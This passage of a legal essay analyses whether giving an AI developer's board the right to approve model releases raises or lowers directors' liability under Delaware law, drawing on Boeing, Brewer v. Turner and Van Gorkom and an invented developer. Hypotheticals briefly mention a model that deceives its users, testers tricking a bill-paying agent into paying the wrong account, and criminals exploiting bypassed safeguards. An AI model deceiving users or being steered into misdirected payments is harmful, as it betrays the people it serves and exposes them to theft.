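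An expert for the stockholders estimated the company's losses at $900 million to $1.4 billion. Strine thought the claims were worth far less, because bad faith is hard to prove, insurance might not cover a judgment and the directors might be unable to pay one. He refused to block the merger. The case then paused for about five years before the Court of Chancery dismissed it because the stockholders could no longer sue on Massey's behalf after losing their shares in the merger, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017). No court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

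### Boeing's production targets and the limits of Massey

In the Boeing case that ended in August 2026, stockholders tried to base a Massey claim on a board approval, alleging that the directors had adopted production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. The board papers gave this allegation some support. In December 2022, for example, management marked staffing, quality, the supply chain and the condition of its factories as yellow or red risks to the 737 MAX production rate.

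Zurn rejected the claim. The stockholders had not alleged that the production targets themselves broke any law, and she held that choosing a production rate is a business decision that courts presume directors make in good faith. The same December 2022 presentation delayed the target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to mid-2023. In her view, such delays supported the presumption of good faith.

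This ruling is probably the closest in Delaware to a suit over a model release, since the directors had approved a plan after reading about its dangers. It is strong evidence against any general rule that approval creates liability. Zurn distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh against possible benefits, from violations of positive law, which they may not choose. If an AI developer's board reads that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws and decides that the benefits outweigh the danger, its conduct is much closer to that of Boeing's directors than to what Massey's directors were accused of.

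### Brewer v. Turner and delay for the sake of revenue

*Brewer v. Turner*, a 2025 case about overdraft fees at Regions Bank, better supports the view that knowledge exposes directors to liability. The bank charged some customers a fee when their balance covered a purchase at authorization but had fallen too low by the time the payment settled. The *Regions Bank Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, covers fees charged between August 2018 and July 2021.

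In November 2019 Regions' directors received a draft legal complaint from Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel. Lee mainly accused the bank of discriminating against him, according to Weinstein, Richter and Ranga in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*. But he also alleged that it had fired him for questioning the legality of the fees, and he explained in detail which rules they broke. Regions settled with him within two weeks. The board discussed his complaint, hired a law firm to investigate and extended the work of an internal group to cover the fees, but Regions did not stop charging them until July 2021.

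Regions later paid $191 million under an agreement with the CFPB, made up of $141 million it had overcharged customers and a $50 million penalty. It denied the regulator's findings. Katherine Brewer, a stockholder, sued to recover the full amount from the company's directors and officers.

A board that responds to a red flag usually avoids liability, even if its response is slow or ineffective. But the alleged reason for the bank's delay led McCormick to refuse to dismiss the main claim in September 2025. The CFPB had found that the bank knew the fee was illegal and could have stopped charging it as early as 2019. The bank kept charging it while looking for other fees to replace the revenue, although its compliance staff had advised that dropping the fee first would carry less risk. McCormick held that a judge can infer bad faith when a board consciously delays correcting a practice it knows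 is illegal.

The directors pointed out that they had hired lawyers, but McCormick replied that hiring a lawyer to look into a problem is not enough to rule out bad faith. The minutes Regions had given Brewer were largely redacted, so they did not show what the law firm had found or recommended. The directors also argued that a July 2018 bulletin had said only that such fees might be illegal. But Lee had told the board that the fees were illegal, and the CFPB had penalized the bank on that basis. McCormick said the directors could offer expert evidence to the contrary later in the case.

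McCormick found that nine of the fourteen directors on the board when Brewer sued faced a substantial likelihood of liability, two more than Brewer needed. She dismissed the claims against the officers and against directors who had joined after the events. She did not decide Brewer's Massey claim because the red-flag claim was enough to let the case continue.

The remaining defendants asked for permission to appeal before trial. McCormick refused in October 2025, and the Delaware Supreme Court refused in December in *John M. Turner, Jr. v. Katherine Richards Brewer* (2025). It held that the case was not exceptional enough to justify the disruption of an early appeal. It did not rule on whether the directors had acted in bad faith, and it did not endorse everything in McCormick's opinion.

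*Brewer* suggests a danger for a board that approves every release, because developers regularly replace their models with new versions. If lawyers tell the directors that a feature is illegal, and the board approves three more versions that still have it, a plaintiff can point to three dated decisions to continue the violation. A plaintiff suing a board that never votes on releases would have to infer a similar choice from the passage of time, as Brewer did.

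The case also weakens the argument that approval rights create the exposure. Lee's complaint warned Regions' directors about the fees without asking them to approve anything. McCormick did not need a record of each director reading it. She thought it reasonable to infer that the board knew about the complaint, since it had gone to the audit committee and Lee had been a senior lawyer whose job included identifying legal risks. Directors with only a notice right might receive the same release file as directors who must approve the release, and would then know just as much. An approval right adds most to directors' exposure if they would not otherwise have seen the warning.

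Boeing's directors had also heard about continuing noncompliance. They received reports that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and in 2023 management told them its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a problem management was trying to fix. In *Brewer*, by contrast, a regulator had concluded after a long investigation that the company chose to wait because the illegal practice was profitable. McCormick called that fact unusual, and few plaintiffs will have similar evidence.

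She also provided a better guide to the odds than the earlier tally of nine opinions. By her count, the Delaware Court of Chancery had dismissed nearly 80% of the oversight claims brought in derivative suits since *Marchand*. Her list names 37 rulings, including seven in which the court refused to dismiss, though she warned that she had compiled it quickly and might have missed some. The Boeing dismissal came later, and Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) concludes from it that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after a widely reported event.

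### Which board papers stockholders can obtain

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets stockholders inspect company records before suing if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They have few other sources of evidence at the start of a derivative suit. In the Boeing case, the plaintiffs wanted documents that the company had already handed over in a related federal case. Zurn ruled that they had to rely on the records they had obtained under section 220 until the court decided the motion to dismiss, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* in Today's General Counsel.

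Delaware's legislature narrowed section 220 in March 2025. Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity". The company has five business days to respond and can limit how they use and share what they receive. Weinstein and colleagues expect the changes to discourage some oversight claims.

The amended section also lists the documents that count as books and records, including minutes of board and committee meetings and materials given to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken" by it. The list does not include ordinary staff emails, and a stockholder who wants documents outside it generally has to meet a much higher standard.

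These changes strengthen the argument that an approval right increases directors' exposure. Suppose engineers warn one another in internal messages that a model's safeguards are easy to defeat, and their manager puts the warning on a slide for the board. A stockholder will probably struggle to get the messages before suing, but the slide is much easier to get if the directors used it in deciding whether to approve the release, because approving a release is plainly a board action.

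If the directors had only a notice right, the company could argue that it sent them the slide for information, not in connection with any board action. This reading would give directors with weaker authority a real advantage, because a plaintiff might be unable to obtain the best evidence of what they knew. The advantage would be smaller if they discussed the slide at a meeting, since the minutes are on the list whether or not the board voted. But minutes often describe a discussion in a sentence or two, and a plaintiff may need the slide to show how serious the warning was.

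There is little evidence yet of how much the amendment matters in practice. Brewer filed her suit in 2023, and the Boeing plaintiffs had collected their records by February 2025, so neither case shows what a stockholder can get under the new text.

Companies can also redact legal advice from the documents they produce, but *Brewer* shows that this can backfire. If an AI developer redacts its lawyers' advice on a release, the directors may be unable to show at the motion to dismiss that the lawyers thought the release was legal. Weinstein and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fuller minutes that record how the board responded to a warning, and redacting less when producing them.

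### The worst facts for an approving board

Directors who approve a release would be most exposed to liability if they overrode the company's safety staff, broke its published release criteria or waived a required test. In each case, their exposure would depend on whether the board papers showed a legal problem or only a risky decision.

Directors may disagree with their staff. If the head of safety recommends waiting three months because a model sometimes deceives its users, and the directors decide after discussion that the existing safeguards are good enough, they have made a business decision. Their position is weaker if the objection is that the release would break a statute or an agreement with a regulator, and weaker still if the minutes show that they went ahead to avoid losing revenue. A plaintiff could then compare the case to *Brewer*, in which the bank protected its income by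 waiting, against its compliance staff's advice.

Suppose a developer publishes release criteria that rule out any model scoring above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities, and its board then approves such a model. Breaking the company's own criteria would not by itself support a Massey claim, because they are not positive law unless a statute or a regulator's order makes them binding. But the directors could hardly say they had missed the significance of the score, because the company had explained it in advance. If they also let the company keep telling the public that it followed the criteria, they would invite comparison with *Clovis*, in which the directors allegedly knew that public statements about drug trials were wrong.

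Waiving a test that the law requires would be the most damaging of the three. A briefing paper might tell the directors that staff have not run the test, that the company's lawyers consider it mandatory, and that running it would delay the launch until after a competitor's. If the directors then voted to release the model, a plaintiff would have nearly everything needed for a Massey claim in a single document. A long and careful discussion would not help the directors, because they have no discretion to break the law for profit.

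Their best defense would be real doubt about what the law required. Zurn noted that courts do not infer bad faith in hindsight when a director assessing a legal risk honestly believed that the company was acting lawfully. If the lawyers advised that the test probably did not apply to this model, the directors could rely on that advice even if a regulator later disagreed. Regions' directors argued that the law was uncertain but did not win dismissal at the pleading stage, partly because a senior lawyer had told them plainly that the fees were illegal.

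Directors with only a notice right could face much the same claim if they received that briefing paper a week before the launch and did nothing. They would know about the violation and would still have the board's general power to stop the release. They would have a better defense than an approving board if the paper arrived too late for them to act, or if management had not mentioned the missing test in it.

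## The view that approving releases protects directors

The opposing argument is that voting on a release lowers directors' risk of liability. Delaware judges are reluctant to review a board's decisions but more willing to question its failure to act. Directors who decide on a release may therefore be better protected than directors who leave it to executives and later have to explain why they did nothing.

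### Board decisions and unconsidered inaction

In *Caremark*, Allen distinguished between losses caused by a bad board decision and losses caused by "an unconsidered failure of the board to act" when proper attention might have prevented them. The business judgment rule normally protects the decision if the directors considered it in good faith or otherwise reached it by a rational process. When the rule applies, directors are not liable even if a judge or jury thinks the decision was stupid or egregious.

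Allen thought judges and juries were badly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that doing so would hurt investors in the long run. Stockholders who want better judgment can elect different directors. He quoted the federal judge Learned Hand, who had asked in an earlier case, "Must a director guarantee that his judgment is good?" The State of Delaware's own guide to the subject calls the business judgment rule the centerpiece of its corporation law.

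Courts do not give the same deference to a board that failed to act because it never considered the matter. Allen noted that the law requires boards to authorize only the most significant acts, such as mergers, changes in capital structure and the appointment of a chief executive. Employees far below the board make most other decisions, and some of these can badly damage a company. One of his examples was the securities firm Kidder, Peabody, which replaced its senior managers after discovering large losses from a trader's phantom trades.

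If executives release a model that the board has never discussed, a stockholder can blame any loss on the board's inattention. If the directors vote for the release, the loss follows from a board decision, and the stockholder has to overcome the business judgment rule.

In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), a stockholder sued directors who had agreed to keep paying the owner of 47% of the company's stock even if he became unable to work. The Delaware Supreme Court said that the business judgment rule "operates only in the context of director action". The rule does not apply when directors have abdicated their functions or, without a conscious decision, failed to act, but it can cover "a conscious decision to refrain from acting". Directors can therefore claim its protection for leaving a faulty model available only if they considered withdrawing it and decided not to.

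*Aronson* also answers part of the case against approval rights. The lower court had let the suit go ahead without a demand on the board because the directors who had approved the payments might be liable for them. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the threat of liability for approving a transaction does not by itself disqualify directors from deciding whether the company should sue, except in the rare case where the transaction is so egregious on its face that no valid business judgment could support it. Without this rule, a plaintiff could avoid the demand requirement by suing directors over something they had approved.

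If the company has an exculpation clause, decisions and inaction differ less than Allen's distinction suggests, because a plaintiff seeking damages has to show bad faith in either case. Zurn wrote in her 2026 Boeing ruling that courts presume good faith in directors' oversight, including their responses to reports of serious legal risk. A board with only a notice right gets the same presumption. A vote helps directors mainly as evidence that they considered the release. A plaintiff then has to argue that their deliberation was a sham or that they knowingly chose to break the law.

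### The danger of knowing and not responding

On this view, a notice right is riskier for directors than an approval right, because it gives them knowledge without a procedure that forces them to respond. Suppose an AI developer's safety team emails the directors nine days before a launch to report that outside testers got past the new model's safeguards in an afternoon. Nobody puts the report on a meeting agenda, and each director assumes that another has raised it with the chief executive. The company releases the model, and criminals then use it to break into a hospital network.

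A stockholder could argue that the directors knew of the danger, had the power to stop the release and did nothing. The directors might reply that they had read the report and thought the remaining safeguards were good enough, which would be a conscious decision of the kind that *Aronson* protects. But they would have no minutes or resolution to support this account, and a judge might find it hard to distinguish from neglect. The *Clovis* directors had a similar problem, since they received the trial data and nothing in the stockholders' documents showed that they had questioned it.

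The same neglect has a different result under an approval right. If nobody puts the report on an agenda, the board doesn't vote and the company cannot release the model. The directors' inattention may cost the company revenue, but it cannot lead to the public release of a dangerous model. The best argument that an approval right protects directors is that it prevents the harm that would lead to a lawsuit, so their protection does not depend on how a judge later reads the minutes.

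A board with a notice right can get some of the same benefit with little effort by requiring executives to send every release notice in time for a scheduled meeting and having the minutes record whether the directors decided to intervene. A considered decision to let the release go ahead should then receive the same deference as a vote to approve it. This is still less reliable than an approval right, because the release goes ahead on schedule if the meeting is canceled.

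### Relying on officers and experts

Few directors can judge a model's safety tests themselves, so their legal position depends heavily on whose judgment they may rely on. Subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, officers, board committee reports and outside experts. Outside advisers must be chosen carefully, and the director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's professional or expert competence.

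Delaware law had offered this kind of protection for more than sixty years, according to Uebler (2010). Skadden (2014) considers the ability to rely on others central to many directors' willingness to serve despite the risk to their money and reputations.

Directors with an approval right can refuse to vote until they have reports they can rely on, such as a written evaluation from the safety staff and a legal opinion on whether the release complies with the law. If a committee reviews releases, the other directors can rely on its report. Directors with only a notice right can also rely on what they receive, since section 141(e) is not limited to votes, but they are more likely to get only what the executives choose to send.

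The conditions on relying on outside advisers could limit directors' protection when a developer hires a testing firm. If the directors knew that management had replaced a strict firm with a lenient one so that a model would pass, they would struggle to show that they relied on the new firm's report in good faith.

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows how a board can lose this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, had privately suggested to the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker that he buy the company for $55 a share. Van Gorkom based the price on what a buyer could finance, without any study of what the company was worth. He called a board meeting on a Friday for the next day, and most of the directors arrived without knowing its purpose.

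Van Gorkom spoke to the directors for twenty minutes about a merger agreement he had not read, and copies came too late for them to study. The chief financial officer said that $55 was at the low end of the fair price range, but no director asked him why. Nor did they ask the senior managers, most of whom opposed the deal. The directors approved it after about two hours, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening.

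Mitchell (2023) recounts in *Proceduralism* that the court held the directors grossly negligent, which alarmed the business and legal worlds. Four of the outside directors were chief executives and another was a former business school dean, but their experience did not protect them. They could not rely on Van Gorkom's presentation, because he knew too little about the agreement, or on the financial officer's remarks, because the officer had not tried to value the company in his study. A report protects directors only if it concerns the matter they are deciding and deserves "good faith, not blind, reliance".

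Directors of an AI developer could make similar mistakes. A slide showing that a new model writes better code than its competitors is little evidence of whether criminals can misuse it, so directors could not rely on it to judge the model safe. An executive's assurance that the tests went well would be weak support if the executive had not read the results.

Trans Union's directors argued that the court should consider everything they had learned in the four months after the meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court judged their original decision only on the information reasonably available when they made it. If a board approves a model on Monday and receives its safety results on Friday, good results cannot make Monday's vote an informed one, though the directors can still reconsider the release properly on Friday.

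A vote as careless as Trans Union's would now carry much less personal risk for directors, because an exculpation clause would normally cover it and, under the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Zuckerberg*, it would not by itself excuse demand. The plaintiffs in *Van Gorkom* had not alleged bad faith, and the court presumed that the directors had acted honestly. The case is a poor argument for quick approvals, but it offers some support for the view that voting protects directors, because even that vote amounted only to gross negligence.

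### A release review as the board's reporting system

*Marchand* requires directors to try to set up a board-level system for monitoring mission-critical risks, and a well-designed release review could be a large part of one. Suppose a developer's policy bars the release of any new model until a board committee has received the test results, including failures, and the head of safety's recommendation. Executives then have a strong incentive to send this information, because the company cannot earn money from the model without the committee's vote. If the company releases models regularly, the reviews also keep safety on the committee's agenda.

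In a passage that Zurn quotes, *Marchand* gives directors "great discretion to design context- and industry-specific approaches" to oversight. That language does not require a board to approve releases or suggest that a release review would be an unsuitable method.

Directors who reviewed a model only before its release would not learn that users had found a way around the safeguards a month after launch. They would also miss the risks of a model that employees use inside the company for months before anyone proposes releasing it. They would need reports on incidents and internal use between votes.

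Board approval could also become a formality. A company that releases a new version every two weeks would send its directors about 26 files a year. If they approved each one in five minutes without asking a question, a stockholder could argue that they had abdicated their role or never made a good faith effort to oversee safety. The claim would be strongest if the board minutes showed that directors regularly approved models the day after launch, or if a director had written in an email that the votes were only for show.

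Most careless reviews would not leave evidence of bad faith. If real test results reached the directors, a court would probably treat hurried votes as poor oversight, which is not enough for liability under *Stone*. A rubber-stamp review is more likely to fail as a defense when the files contain clear warnings of illegality, because the directors' signatures then suggest that they saw the warnings and ignored them.

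### The second Boeing case

The Boeing decision of August 13, 2026 is the most important recent support for the view that approving releases protects directors. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

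According to Zurn, investigators found that Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the plane's fuselage with defective rivets. To reach them, Boeing workers removed four bolts and opened the door plug. They replaced the rivets but closed the plug without reinstalling the bolts, and there was no quality inspection or record of what they had removed. Nobody working on the job that day had experience with door plugs. After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. In its audit, the FAA alleged 97 instances of noncompliance.

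Three pension funds sued twenty-five current and former directors and officers, but could not plausibly say that the board had no system for monitoring safety. The settlement of the first Boeing case had created a board committee on aerospace safety, made up of independent directors with extensive experience in fields such as engineering and aviation. The committee met at least twenty-three times between January 2022 and July 2024 and received reports on known safety risks, recent incidents and employees' concerns. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the audit committee received a yearly report on compliance.

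The funds argued instead that these reports contained dozens of red flags. Zurn replied that their theory risked turning Boeing's extensive reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". To count as a red flag, a warning must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern misconduct similar to what caused the company's loss. Zurn found that none of the warnings met this standard.

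| What the directors learned | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|
| Boeing had an inexperienced workforce, and defects and delays meant that employees had to redo work or do it out of sequence | These were business risks, not signs of illegality |
| The FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of compliance action | The reports did not show what the letters and notices were about |
| Employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete | Management was working on the problem and reporting its efforts |
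| Employees left debris in aircraft and controlled tools poorly, and some allegedly faced retaliation for raising safety concerns | The funds did not connect these problems to the accident |

The ruling's treatment of the FAA letters weakens the view that more information protects directors. Boeing later acknowledged in a proposed plea agreement that the FAA had taken many actions over the company's policy on removals. These actions were perhaps the most relevant warning of all, because a missing removal record was also part of the door plug accident. They did not count against the directors because the funds had not shown that the directors knew what the actions were about. A detailed release file could deprive an AI developer's directors of the same defense, and they would then have to show that they had responded to any warning in it.

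The funds also challenged the board's approval of production targets, but Zurn treated that approval as a business decision presumed to be in good faith. The directors knew about general safety risks, but she found it unreasonable to infer from this that they knew Boeing could not meet the targets safely and legally.

Board papers supported the presumption. In an April 2023 presentation, management rated supplier disruptions, deliveries and the planned production increase as yellow risks, described efforts to stabilize production, and concluded that the target rate was "proceeding with manageable risk". Boeing had paused 737 production three times in 2022, and it sometimes delayed an increase when it found defects or a regulator ordered changes.

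Directors who approved a risky model could likewise say they had weighed an informed assessment of its dangers. Their defense would be stronger if they had sometimes postponed a release or demanded more safeguards than if they had approved every model on its planned date, whatever the tests showed.

Finally, the funds argued that the directors could not consider a demand impartially because related federal securities claims against them had survived a motion to dismiss in Virginia. Zurn rejected this argument. The federal judge had not explained the findings on the directors' state of mind, and the case concerned what Boeing had told investors about its oversight and did not settle whether the directors had failed in bad faith to oversee safety.

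Law firms that commented on the decision drew encouraging lessons for boards. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) describes the opinion as one of the most detailed Delaware accounts of adequate oversight of a mission-critical risk. It says that Boeing's documents helped the directors by recording a problem's cause, who was responsible for it and what the company was doing about it. Wachtell Lipton (2026) calls a properly documented effort to monitor risk a "bulwark" against liability. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026) make a similar point in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, though their firm represented Boeing and the individual defendants.

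These lessons are mostly about reporting and follow-up, which do not require an approval right. Boeing's directors did not vote on whether to deliver the plane that lost its door plug, and no one suggested that they should have. It is also unclear whether the board made the decisions to slow production. Skadden says that the board agreed to slow production for safety and quality, but Zurn attributes the delay in the December 2022 presentation to management. The case shows that directors can approve a risky plan without losing the presumption of good faith, but not that they would have been worse off if they had only received notice of the plan.

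The ruling also depended on how little illegality the funds had alleged, and Zurn thought they pressed their *Massey* argument only half-heartedly. If the board papers had shown that workers could meet the targets only by skipping inspections the FAA required, the directors could not have defended their approval as a business decision.

Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, identify other facts that could distinguish a later case. Boeing had spent years reforming its safety systems, no evidence showed that the board had deliberately delayed compliance, and the injuries were minor. Zurn did not rely on the small number of injuries, but another judge might be less willing to read ambiguous warnings in the directors' favor after a disaster that killed hundreds of people. Yim and colleagues also contrast her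 approach with McCormick's broader view of bad faith in *Brewer*, decided less than a year earlier. The facts differed, but the contrast makes it risky for directors to assume that every judge would read their board papers as generously as Zurn did.

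## One harmful release under five forms of board authority

The two views are easier to compare on a single set of facts. Larkfield is an invented AI developer incorporated in Delaware. Its ten directors include the chief executive and a safety committee of four others. Larkfield is about to release an AI agent that pays customers' bills. The company has publicly promised not to release any model that fails more than 1 in 100 safety trials, but testers tricked this agent into paying the wrong account in 3 of 100. Larkfield releases it anyway. Thieves use the testers' trick, and refunds, lawsuits and lost contracts cost the company $400 million. A stockholder then brings a derivative suit.

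In this example, Larkfield's charter has the broadest exculpation clause Delaware allows, no director made money from the release, and the other nine directors are independent of the chief executive. Until stated otherwise, no law makes the 1-in-100 limit binding.

An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 would fail at least three times in about 8% of 100-trial tests. Directors could therefore honestly doubt that the agent was over the limit, though they could also have asked for 1,000 more trials.

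### What the directors did under each form

Under a notice right, the head of safety emails the result to all ten directors on Monday. Nobody replies, and the chief executive releases the agent on Friday. The directors made no decision, so the stockholder would accuse them of ignoring a red flag. The stockholder must then prove that they understood the warning and consciously did nothing about it. A director who missed the email was careless, which the exculpation clause covers.

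Suppose the safety committee has the right to delay any release for 30 days but doesn't use it before the launch. The claim, the required state of mind and the effect of the clause are the same. The failure is easier to describe, because 30 days would have been enough for the extra trials. But the stockholder would have trouble proving causation. If the chief executive would have released the same agent on day 31, the delay would have prevented little of the loss. The stockholder would need evidence that the delay would have led to a repair, or would have to argue that the committee should have asked the full board to stop the release.

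A veto would have stopped the release, which makes causation simpler. The main question is whether the committee considered a veto. If its members discussed the 3-in-100 result and chose not to object, they made a conscious decision to refrain from acting, which the business judgment rule can protect. If they never met, the stockholder has another red-flag claim and must again prove bad faith to overcome the clause.

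If the board has an approval right, the directors vote to approve the release. The stockholder could claim the vote was grossly negligent, but the clause would bar damages. A Massey claim would avoid the clause, but it requires proof that the directors knew the release was illegal. Here they have broken only a company promise.

Under a reversal right, the directors have no special role before the launch. The stockholder would ask what they did once they heard about the thefts, and would bring a red-flag claim if they knowingly ignored the reports. The clause would protect them if they were merely slow to understand what the reports meant.

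### How much the directors' state of mind matters

If the directors never learned of the test result, they could not have consciously ignored it. In *Brewer v. Turner*, McCormick (2025) dismissed the claims against four former Regions directors because they had left the board before the whistleblower's complaint arrived. She also refused to treat a regulators' webinar and a federal publication about overdraft fees as red flags, since nothing suggested the board had learned of them. But ignorance would not protect Larkfield's directors if they had made no effort to set up a way to hear about safety, which was the problem in *Marchand*.

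Directors who knew the result and judged the risk acceptable have a strong defense under all five forms, because they can have acted in good faith even if their judgment was badly wrong. They might have thought, for example, that the sample was too small to prove much, or that a limit on the size of each payment would contain the damage.

Finally, suppose a regulator's order had made the 1-in-100 limit binding and Larkfield's lawyers had told the directors that the release would violate it. Directors with an approval right would then face a Massey claim. Directors with only a notice right would face a similar claim for knowingly letting the company break the law, if they had time to use the board's general power to intervene. The clause would not protect either group from these claims.

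| Form of authority | Unaware of the test result | Knew it and judged the risk acceptable | Knew the release was illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice right | Protected if the board had a real safety reporting system | Protected, but may have no record of their reasoning | Exposed if they had time to intervene |
| Delay right | Protected on the same condition | Protected, especially if they recorded why they did not delay | Exposed, but a short delay might have prevented little of the loss |
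| Veto right | Protected on the same condition | Protected, especially if minutes show that they considered a veto | Exposed for letting the release go ahead |
| Approval right | Protected unless they knowingly voted without any safety information | Protected as a business decision | Exposed, with the vote as direct evidence |
| Reversal right | Protected on the same condition, until incident reports reach them | Protected while they respond to new reports in good faith | Exposed for leaving the agent available |

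A director's state of mind affects the outcome much more than the form of authority does. Under any of the five forms, a director who knows the release is illegal, rather than judging its risk acceptable, loses the clause's protection and could owe a share of $400 million. If the director's knowledge stays the same, changing the form mostly affects the evidence and the causal argument.

The form of board authority still matters indirectly, because directors who must approve a release are more likely to see the test result. If the release is illegal, that knowledge exposes them to liability, but it also gives them the chance to refuse approval.

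### A chief executive who decides alone

The form of authority has a larger effect on the chief executive's liability. Suppose the chief executive releases the agent after five minutes' thought, without opening the test report. In a derivative suit, the clause would not protect the chief executive, who could owe Larkfield damages for gross negligence. It would protect the directors from damages if the board had approved the release just as carelessly.

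The difference comes from a change to section 102(b)(7) that took effect on August 1, 2022. Before then, an exculpation clause could cover only directors. *Amendments to the DGCL Permit Officer Exculpation* (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2022) traces the change to merger lawsuits, in which stockholders had begun suing the officers who prepared misleading documents. In one case, *Morrison v. Berry*, the court dismissed the claims against the directors but let gross negligence claims proceed against the general counsel and the chief executive. Zeberkiewicz and Greco, whose firm helped draft the amendment, call such results perverse because the directors were the ones responsible for giving stockholders the facts.

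The amendment dealt mainly with that problem. A company can now protect officers when stockholders sue over their own losses, as they often do after a merger. But under the Delaware Code's *Title 8, Corporations*, the clause cannot protect an officer in "any action by or in the right of the corporation", which includes derivative suits and suits by the company itself. The 2026 amendments changed three other sections but not this exception, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

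Officers are at a further disadvantage because section 141(e), which protects good-faith reliance on staff and experts, names only directors and members of board committees. A chief executive who trusted the head of safety's summary could still cite that reliance against a claim of gross negligence, but could not claim the statute's full protection.

Gross negligence remains hard to prove. One Delaware decision that Zeberkiewicz and Greco cite describes it as "a devil-may-care attitude or indifference to duty amounting to recklessness". A chief executive who read the result, questioned the testers and decided that three failures could be chance would probably not fit that description, but one who refused to look at any test results before launch might.

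Even in suits where an officer clause can apply, it covers only some officers, including the chief executive, the chief financial and legal officers, executives listed in the company's securities filings as among its best paid, and anyone who has agreed in writing to count as an officer for this purpose. Larkfield's head of safety might not be covered.

These rules give a chief executive a reason to want the board's approval even when the directors would prefer not to vote. In 1986, when the first exculpation statute excluded officers, two Delaware lawyers, Lewis Black and Gilchrist Sparks, predicted that officers would take controversial decisions to the board more often and then cite its approval as protection. That protection would be weak if the chief executive had hidden the 3-in-100 result from the directors.

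### Approval by the full board or by a committee

A stockholder who sues without first making a demand on the board has to show that at least half of the directors could not consider a demand impartially. On a board of ten, five are enough.

Larkfield's board could let its safety committee approve releases. The Delaware Code lets a committee of a company Larkfield's age exercise almost all of the board's powers, except over bylaws and most matters that the statute requires stockholders to approve. Unless the company has set a different quorum, three of the committee's four members must attend, and a majority of those present decides. Two of Larkfield's ten directors could therefore approve the agent. If the full board decided instead, six directors would have to attend, and four of them could approve it.

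The results below assume that the stockholder made no demand and that no director is disqualified for any reason other than likely liability.

| Who approved the release, and what they knew | Directors likely to be liable | Can the suit go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten directors, carelessly but in good faith | 0 | No |
| The four committee members, knowing it was illegal | 4 | No |
| The same four, at the request of a chief executive who also knew | 5 | Yes |
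| All ten directors, knowing it was illegal | 10 | Yes |
| All ten, knowing it was illegal, but six leave and the company replaces them before the suit | 4 | No |

Under the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Zuckerberg*, even a unanimous vote by the full board does not let a stockholder sue on the company's behalf if the directors were merely careless. If the stockholder can plead bad faith, whether the suit can proceed depends on how many directors were involved. Committee approval can then leave six untainted directors in control of the company's claims against the other four.

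This protection is fragile because the chief executive sits on the board. Four committee members and the chief executive make up half of the board. The chief executive might count as the fifth director even without knowing that the release was illegal, because the clause would not cover an officer's gross negligence in a derivative suit. The stockholder would probably have to show that this claim was closely related to the claims against the committee. McCormick cites an earlier ruling that directors cannot impartially consider a claim against their co-defendants if they face likely liability on matching facts.

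A court can also infer that the other directors knew what a committee knew. Because McCormick inferred that Regions' whole board knew of the whistleblower's complaint, one director who was not on the audit committee remained a defendant. In December 2019, the committee's chair had told the full board that the committee was satisfied with the bank's plans and that changes to its overdraft practices would take 14 to 18 months. If Larkfield's committee reported to the board that it had approved the agent despite legal advice, the other six directors could lose the protection of delegation. A report that mentioned only a satisfactory safety review would expose them to much less risk, since directors can rely in good faith on a committee's work.

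The last row of the table reflects the rule that courts assess the board in office when the stockholder files a valid claim. A company can't defeat the suit by replacing directors afterwards, but ordinary turnover before the filing can help the company. Five of the fourteen Regions directors in office when Brewer sued had joined after the illegal fees ended.

A suit against the chief executive alone would normally fail at this stage, because the other nine directors could decide whether Larkfield should bring it. Zurn dismissed the claims against thirteen Boeing officers for this reason. She had found that the board could consider a demand, so the decision to sue the officers belonged to the board. The claims against the Regions officers failed instead because Brewer's lawyers did not defend those claims in their brief.

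Bankruptcy could remove this obstacle. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark claim to proceed beyond motion* reports that the administrator of Teligent's Chapter 11 plan brought the claims in that case, and that the court described the alleged lack of a reporting system as "about as close to an utter failure" as it gets. If the $400 million loss bankrupted Larkfield, a plan administrator could sue the chief executive for gross negligence without asking the old board. The four committee members would also lose the benefit of six impartial colleagues, though the clause would still protect them from damages for carelessness.

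### Exposure after release under a reversal right

A reversal right lets directors change their decision for as long as the agent is available. Suppose Larkfield's safety committee can withdraw any model. Two weeks after the launch, the committee receives a report of forty thefts, all by the method the testers had found. Losses so far are $60 million. The engineers recommend taking the agent offline for a month to repair it, but the committee never discusses the report, and the agent stays on the market until losses reach $400 million.

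The stockholder could now accept that the release was a legitimate business decision and sue over the $340 million lost afterwards. McCormick reasoned similarly about Regions, finding it reasonable to infer that the bank could have reduced or avoided the payments if its board had stopped the fees when the complaint arrived.

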